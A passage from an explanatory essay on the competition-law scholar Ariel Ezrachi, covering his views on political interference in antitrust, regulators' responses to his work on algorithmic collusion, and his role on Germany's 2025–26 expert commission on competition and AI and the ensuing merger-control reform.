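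*The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues against early intervention on the grounds that technically competitive newcomers can generally get the money, chips, cloud services and data they need. Events have partly supported this. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the first two had relied on larger partners. The concern about chips and cloud computing is harder to dismiss, because even a successful developer needs both.

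### Political interference

Ezrachi turned from corporate to political power in "The Political Instrumentalization of Competition and Antitrust Enforcement", an article for ProMarket. He appears to have written it in early September 2025, because it mentions reports that the European Commission had delayed its decision on Google's advertising technology for fear of American trade retaliation, but not the €2.95 billion fine that the Commission announced on 5 September.

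His other examples came from earlier that year. In Britain, Marcus Bokkerink resigned as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) under pressure from a government that wanted "pro-business decisions". In the US, President Trump removed two Democratic members of the FTC, and a federal judge ruled the removal illegal. The Department of Justice objected to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper, a maker of networking equipment, but senior officials overrode the objections, and two deputies of the department's antitrust chief lost their jobs. One of them, Roger Alford, called the episode a "pay-to-play scandal".

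Ezrachi's criticism of these politicians can be reconciled with the view in *Sponge* that competition law always takes in outside values, because he objects to how a value enters the decision, not to which value it is. He accepts that governments may set priorities, pursue industrial policy and even overrule an authority in a particular case, as long as they act openly and within the law. He objects when they start from the result they want and bypass the authority without a proper procedure.

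By this test, the E.ON decision was legitimate, since German law provided for it and the ministry gave its reasons. *Sponge* also describes a case that clearly failed the test. In 1971 President Nixon discussed threatening the television networks with an antitrust suit to get better coverage, and said on tape that "our game here is solely political". Ezrachi had already written in 2016 that open bypasses could be legitimate, and criticised officials who choose an outcome first and find the reasons later. But he then used "instrumentalisation" more loosely, for almost any use of the law to pursue goals beyond competition. By 2025 he had narrowed the term to interference outside the rules.

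The test works well for the Juniper merger, if Alford's account is right. The British case is less clear, because the government announced its growth agenda publicly and ministers appoint the CMA's chair, which looks rather like the steering that Ezrachi allows. He points to the intensity of the pressure, but that is a matter of degree. In the FTC case, the dismissals were never secret, and they become lawful if a court decides that a president may dismiss commissioners at will. The test would then give little reason to object to them, although they would damage the agency's independence just as much.

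Others are less sure that independence should come first. The article *Non-Majoritarian Regulators in Democratic Systems* argues that competition authorities need to be more accountable and responsive to democratic demands. Another article on ProMarket asks whether proper antitrust enforcement might really be a barrier to growth. Under Ezrachi's position, a government that believes this could change the law or the authority's priorities, but it would have to do so in public.

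## His advice to competition authorities and governments

Ezrachi has also worked directly with the officials and governments he writes about. His own faculty biography at the University of Oxford describes his work with Stucke on algorithms as "central to policy discussions" at bodies that include the OECD, the House of Lords, the CMA and the competition authorities of Germany and France. The authorities, however, tended to adopt his categories while doubting how urgent the danger was.

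### How authorities received the work on algorithms

The OECD discussed the subject in June 2017, at the meeting for which Ezrachi and Stucke wrote their note. OECD staff accepted in a background paper, *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), that algorithms could widen the grey area between illegal agreements and lawful tacit collusion. They asked whether the law needed a broader definition of an agreement, but left the question open.

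Economists at the CMA borrowed three of the four scenarios for their working paper *Pricing Algorithms* (2018). They considered Hub and Spoke the most immediate risk. They thought algorithms might tip a market into tacit collusion if conditions there already favoured it, but probably not if the market was highly competitive or the products were very different. Ezrachi and Stucke had named much the same conditions, so the disagreement was over how many markets algorithms could tip into tacit collusion.

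The German and French authorities published a joint study, *Algorithms and Competition*, in November 2019. They thought existing law could deal with software that carries out an agreement or connects rivals through a third party. They doubted that laboratory results on programs that arrive at high prices separately would carry over to real markets, and they saw no need yet to change the law for such programs. The findings on German petrol stations came out the following year, so the study doesn't cover them.

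### Three reports on the digital economy

Ezrachi wrote *EU Competition Law Goals and the Digital Economy* (2018) for BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, which he also served as an academic adviser. He argued that EU competition law protects not only low prices but also choice, innovation, fairness and a market structure that leaves room for rivals. This reading suits a consumer group, because many digital services are free and a test based on price would miss most of the harm. But Ezrachi had already described the law as open to several values in *Sponge*.

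Ezrachi belonged to the group that wrote the section on market structure and antitrust in the 2019 report on digital platforms from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The group, led by the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton, argued that digital markets tend to tip towards a single winner, because a service with more users attracts more users and collects more data. It recommended a specialist digital regulator that could make the most powerful platforms work with rival services and review even their small acquisitions. The EU's DMA later required some platforms to work with rivals in certain cases, but it goes less far on acquisitions. Gatekeepers must tell the European Commission about them, and the Commission can use the DMA to ban them only for a limited period, after a gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules.

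The third report, on digitalisation and innovation, came from research the European Commission requested from Ezrachi and Stucke in late 2017. The Commission published it in 2020 as the work of independent experts, so it did not bind the Commission. Ezrachi and Stucke's 2022 book developed the report's argument about how platforms steer innovation.

### Advising agencies and training judges

As a non-governmental adviser to the International Competition Network, Ezrachi takes part in the kind of voluntary cooperation he recommended in 2005. The member agencies invite outside lawyers, economists, academics and consumer representatives to comment on drafts and join working groups, but decide for themselves what to adopt. Many of these advisers come from law firms that represent companies before the same agencies, which is a good reason to include academics.

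The European Commission endorsed and funded his training programmes for European judges. The Commission has an interest in how national courts interpret competition law, so its funding makes the teachers' independence important. Judges may also need more training in future, because companies can sue gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act in national courts, although the Commission is the only public authority that can enforce it. Germany has changed its law to make such claims easier.

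### The German commission on competition and AI

Germany's economics ministry appointed Ezrachi and 14 others to an expert commission on "competition and artificial intelligence", which the governing parties had agreed to set up in their 2025 coalition agreement. The commission met five times from October 2025, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition* (2026), and delivered its final report to the ministers for economic affairs and digital affairs on 28 April 2026.

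The ministry asked the members how to make German and European AI companies competitive and secure Europe's technological sovereignty, with particular attention to competition law. The request combined two aims that can conflict, keeping markets open to newcomers and helping European companies succeed against foreign ones. The German ministry that allowed the E.ON merger in 2002 gave priority to the second.

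The co-chairs were the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, the Düsseldorf competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun, and Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Other members came from Deutsche Telekom, Siemens, SAP, universities and start-ups. Podszun and Ezrachi were the only specialists in competition law. The list of members at the front of the final report, Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), has 14 names and omits Jens Wiese of the investment firm Leitmotif, although Podszun names him as a member in the introduction and the contents page lists an opinion piece by Wiese.

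heise online's *AI and Competition*, a news article about the launch, pointed out that the group included no representatives of civil society. Podszun writes that members served as individuals and that their interests naturally overlapped, though in his view not improperly. One overlap is easy to see. The members recommended that public bodies commit to buying European AI infrastructure. Ferri Abolhassan, the member from Deutsche Telekom, supported this in a signed statement that also advertised the company's new AI data centre.

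The chairs cut the planned year of work to six months. Before each meeting, a few members drafted proposals on its subject and the chairs combined them. The whole group then had at most 150 minutes to agree on a text. The group produced seven principles and 20 recommendations, including a state investment fund of about €300 billion and a 48-hour limit on visa decisions for highly qualified applicants. According to a note at the front of the report, these texts do not necessarily reflect each member's opinion.

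### Enforcing the Digital Markets Act and extending it to AI

Recommendation 11 is closest to Ezrachi's field. The members want the German government to support enforcement of the DMA and of section 19a of the German competition act. Section 19a lets the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, impose special duties on companies that are powerful across many markets. The Bundeskartellamt has designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft as such companies.

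Podszun and three colleagues explain the recommendation in a commentary for which they alone take responsibility. Their main criticism is delay. Companies first complained in 2009 that Google favoured its own shopping service, and the case ended in the EU's highest court in 2024. Under the DMA, the European Commission is supposed to aim for a decision within 12 months of opening a non-compliance case. By April 2026 it had closed three cases in about 13 months each, but two against Alphabet had been running for more than 25 months.

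Podszun's team accept that the Commission can't investigate as thoroughly in one year as in seven. They want companies to file shorter submissions and courts to expect less detailed proof. These changes would speed up investigations, but courts that accept less detailed proof will probably also uphold more mistaken decisions.

The members also want the DMA to cover AI applications. The law already has a category for virtual assistants, which, according to the commentary, fits chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper when its service has 45 million end users and 10,000 business users in the EU, but it is unclear who counts as a chatbot's business user. One proposal is to count the businesses that the chatbot selects for its answers, much as a search engine lists websites. OpenAI, one of Google's main challengers, could then become a gatekeeper and face rules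 similar to Google's.

Cloud computing is already a category, but by April 2026 the European Commission had not named any service in it. Amazon had about 30 per cent of the European market, Microsoft 25 and Google 15. The Commission opened investigations into Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025 and planned to finish them within a year. If it names their services, customers should find it easier to move data to another provider. Podszun's team would also adapt the bans on bundling and on favouring one's own services, which lawmakers wrote with other kinds of platform in mind.

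### Partnerships and hired teams

The second half of Recommendation 11 concerns deals that give a large company influence over an AI developer without an ordinary takeover. The company may buy a minority stake, sign a long-term partnership or hire most of the developer's staff (an "acqui-hire"). The members want stricter control of all three, and new theories of harm to explain how they damage competition.

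German law already requires companies to notify some takeovers of firms with little revenue. The Bundeskartellamt can review these deals if the price is above €400 million and the target has substantial activity in Germany. It could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, or the company's later hiring of nearly all the staff of another developer, Inflection AI, because neither target was active enough in Germany at the time. Podszun's team therefore proposed extending the rule to firms that are likely to become active there.

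They also suggest what new theories of harm might look like. An authority would examine the buyer's whole ecosystem rather than one market at a time, look further ahead, and ask whether the deal leaves fewer independent paths to innovation. Ezrachi and Stucke had written something similar about diversity among innovators, though that doesn't prove Ezrachi supplied the idea. This approach is harder to apply than a test based on prices. The power to examine a deal is of little use without a convincing account of the harm. The European Commission, for example, reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 and cleared it.

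### Ezrachi's statement

In a short signed statement in the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz report, Ezrachi writes that Europe's competitiveness in AI depends on dealing with "the concentration of power across the AI value chain", from chips to applications. He would start with mergers and partnerships. He wants more flexible thresholds for deciding which deals an authority can review, and changes to the criteria and theories of harm used in those reviews to account for AI collaborations and the power of ecosystems.

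He also asks for stronger enforcement against companies that use their power in one market to gain an advantage in another, or to shut out rivals. A company that controls the cloud and sells its own AI model, for instance, could steer its cloud customers towards that model. His advice fits the account of Google and Android that he and Stucke had published the year before.

"Flexible" could mean several things, including the proposal from Podszun's team and a more radical call-in power, which lets an authority choose to review a deal that falls below every threshold. The members did not back call-in powers. The main objection, according to the commentary, is that companies could no longer predict which deals an authority would review. Ezrachi doesn't say which version he prefers. A call-in power would catch more unusual partnerships, but it would also give officials more discretion, and Ezrachi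 has warned about political pressure on authorities.

In the rest of the statement, he argues that enforcement is not enough and that governments should also invest in European infrastructure, help new companies and strengthen the EU's capital markets. This is sensible, because ruling against a cloud provider does not ensure that anyone builds a competing data centre. But public money can also create new dominant firms. As a partial safeguard, Scott Morton, whom the report quotes as an outside expert, suggested that public bodies could refuse to buy from the dominant company and support those in second or third place.

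### The dispute over a moratorium

The most controversial advice was Recommendation 13, which called for a moratorium on new EU digital laws. The members wanted the EU to simplify and apply its existing rules first, and to reject further regulation without evidence of market failure. They therefore advised the German government not to support the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. They reconciled this with their support for the DMA by distinguishing rules that open markets from rules with other purposes, such as data protection.

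Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs disagreed and called for Germany to support the new law in a statement titled *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution*. It also had some reason to object to how the commission reached its advice. Podszun writes that the commission did not discuss the consumer law aspects of AI, yet its members advised against a consumer law.

Ezrachi does not support the moratorium in his statement, whereas another member, the law professor Axel Metzger, repeats the demand in his. If anything, Ezrachi's research is an argument for the Digital Fairness Act. His team found that people of all kinds fall for dark patterns, and manipulative design is one of the law's main targets.

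The European Commission presented its proposal for a digital law on 11 November 2026 (Bergt 2026, *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor*). The law would ban manipulative designs, let users switch off addictive features and require clearer labels on influencers' advertising. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on it.

### What has happened since

At the handover, economics minister Katherina Reiche and digital minister Karsten Wildberger welcomed much of the report, but heise online's *Commission Competition and AI* noted that the details of some proposals were already contentious. The DMA is mostly the EU's responsibility. In July 2026 the European Commission moved to help smaller search engines and AI chatbots compete with Google, according to Tageblatt's *Brüssel macht Druck bei Alphabet* (2026). This probably resulted from two DMA proceedings, already under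 way in April, on rivals' access to Google's search data and Android functions.

Germany's economics ministry published a draft reform of the competition act on 4 June, which Wolters Kluwer's *Germany's 12th GWB Amendment* (2026) describes as reshaping core parts of the system. The federal government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), to the upper house in August. The bill would let the Bundeskartellamt review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target is likely to become substantially active in Germany, generally within two years.

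Suppose an American company pays €500 million for a chatbot developer that has no customers in Germany but plans to launch there next year. The bill would subject this deal to review, which it would escape under the present law. For less worrying deals, the companies could send a short notice, and the authority would have two weeks to demand a full notification.

Podszun's team had proposed this change, but the government justifies the bill by citing the coalition agreement and the limits of the existing threshold, so the commission's influence is uncertain. The bill would also raise the turnover thresholds by 14 to 50 per cent, so companies would have to notify fewer ordinary mergers.

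The industry federation BDI, in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* (2026), complains that the new test creates new uncertainties. The German Startup Association calls it too vague in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). The association's chair, Verena Pausder, had been on the commission with Ezrachi, but she has not necessarily changed her mind, because the members had agreed only on stricter control in general. Start-ups have a particular reason to worry, since their investors often get their money back by selling the company to a larger one.

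By October the bill was before the Bundestag, where the Greens had introduced their own motion (Deutscher Bundestag, *Grüne verlangen verbraucherfreundliches Kartellrecht*, 2026). Experts disagreed about the reform at a hearing on 14 October (Jeglinski, *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*, 2026).

The bill would at least partly meet Ezrachi's request for more flexible thresholds. It would do much less to change the test that a deal must then pass, since its only change to the section on prohibiting mergers concerns newspaper and magazine publishers. However, the Bundeskartellamt could develop a new theory of harm in its next AI case without a new law, and the courts would then decide whether to accept it.
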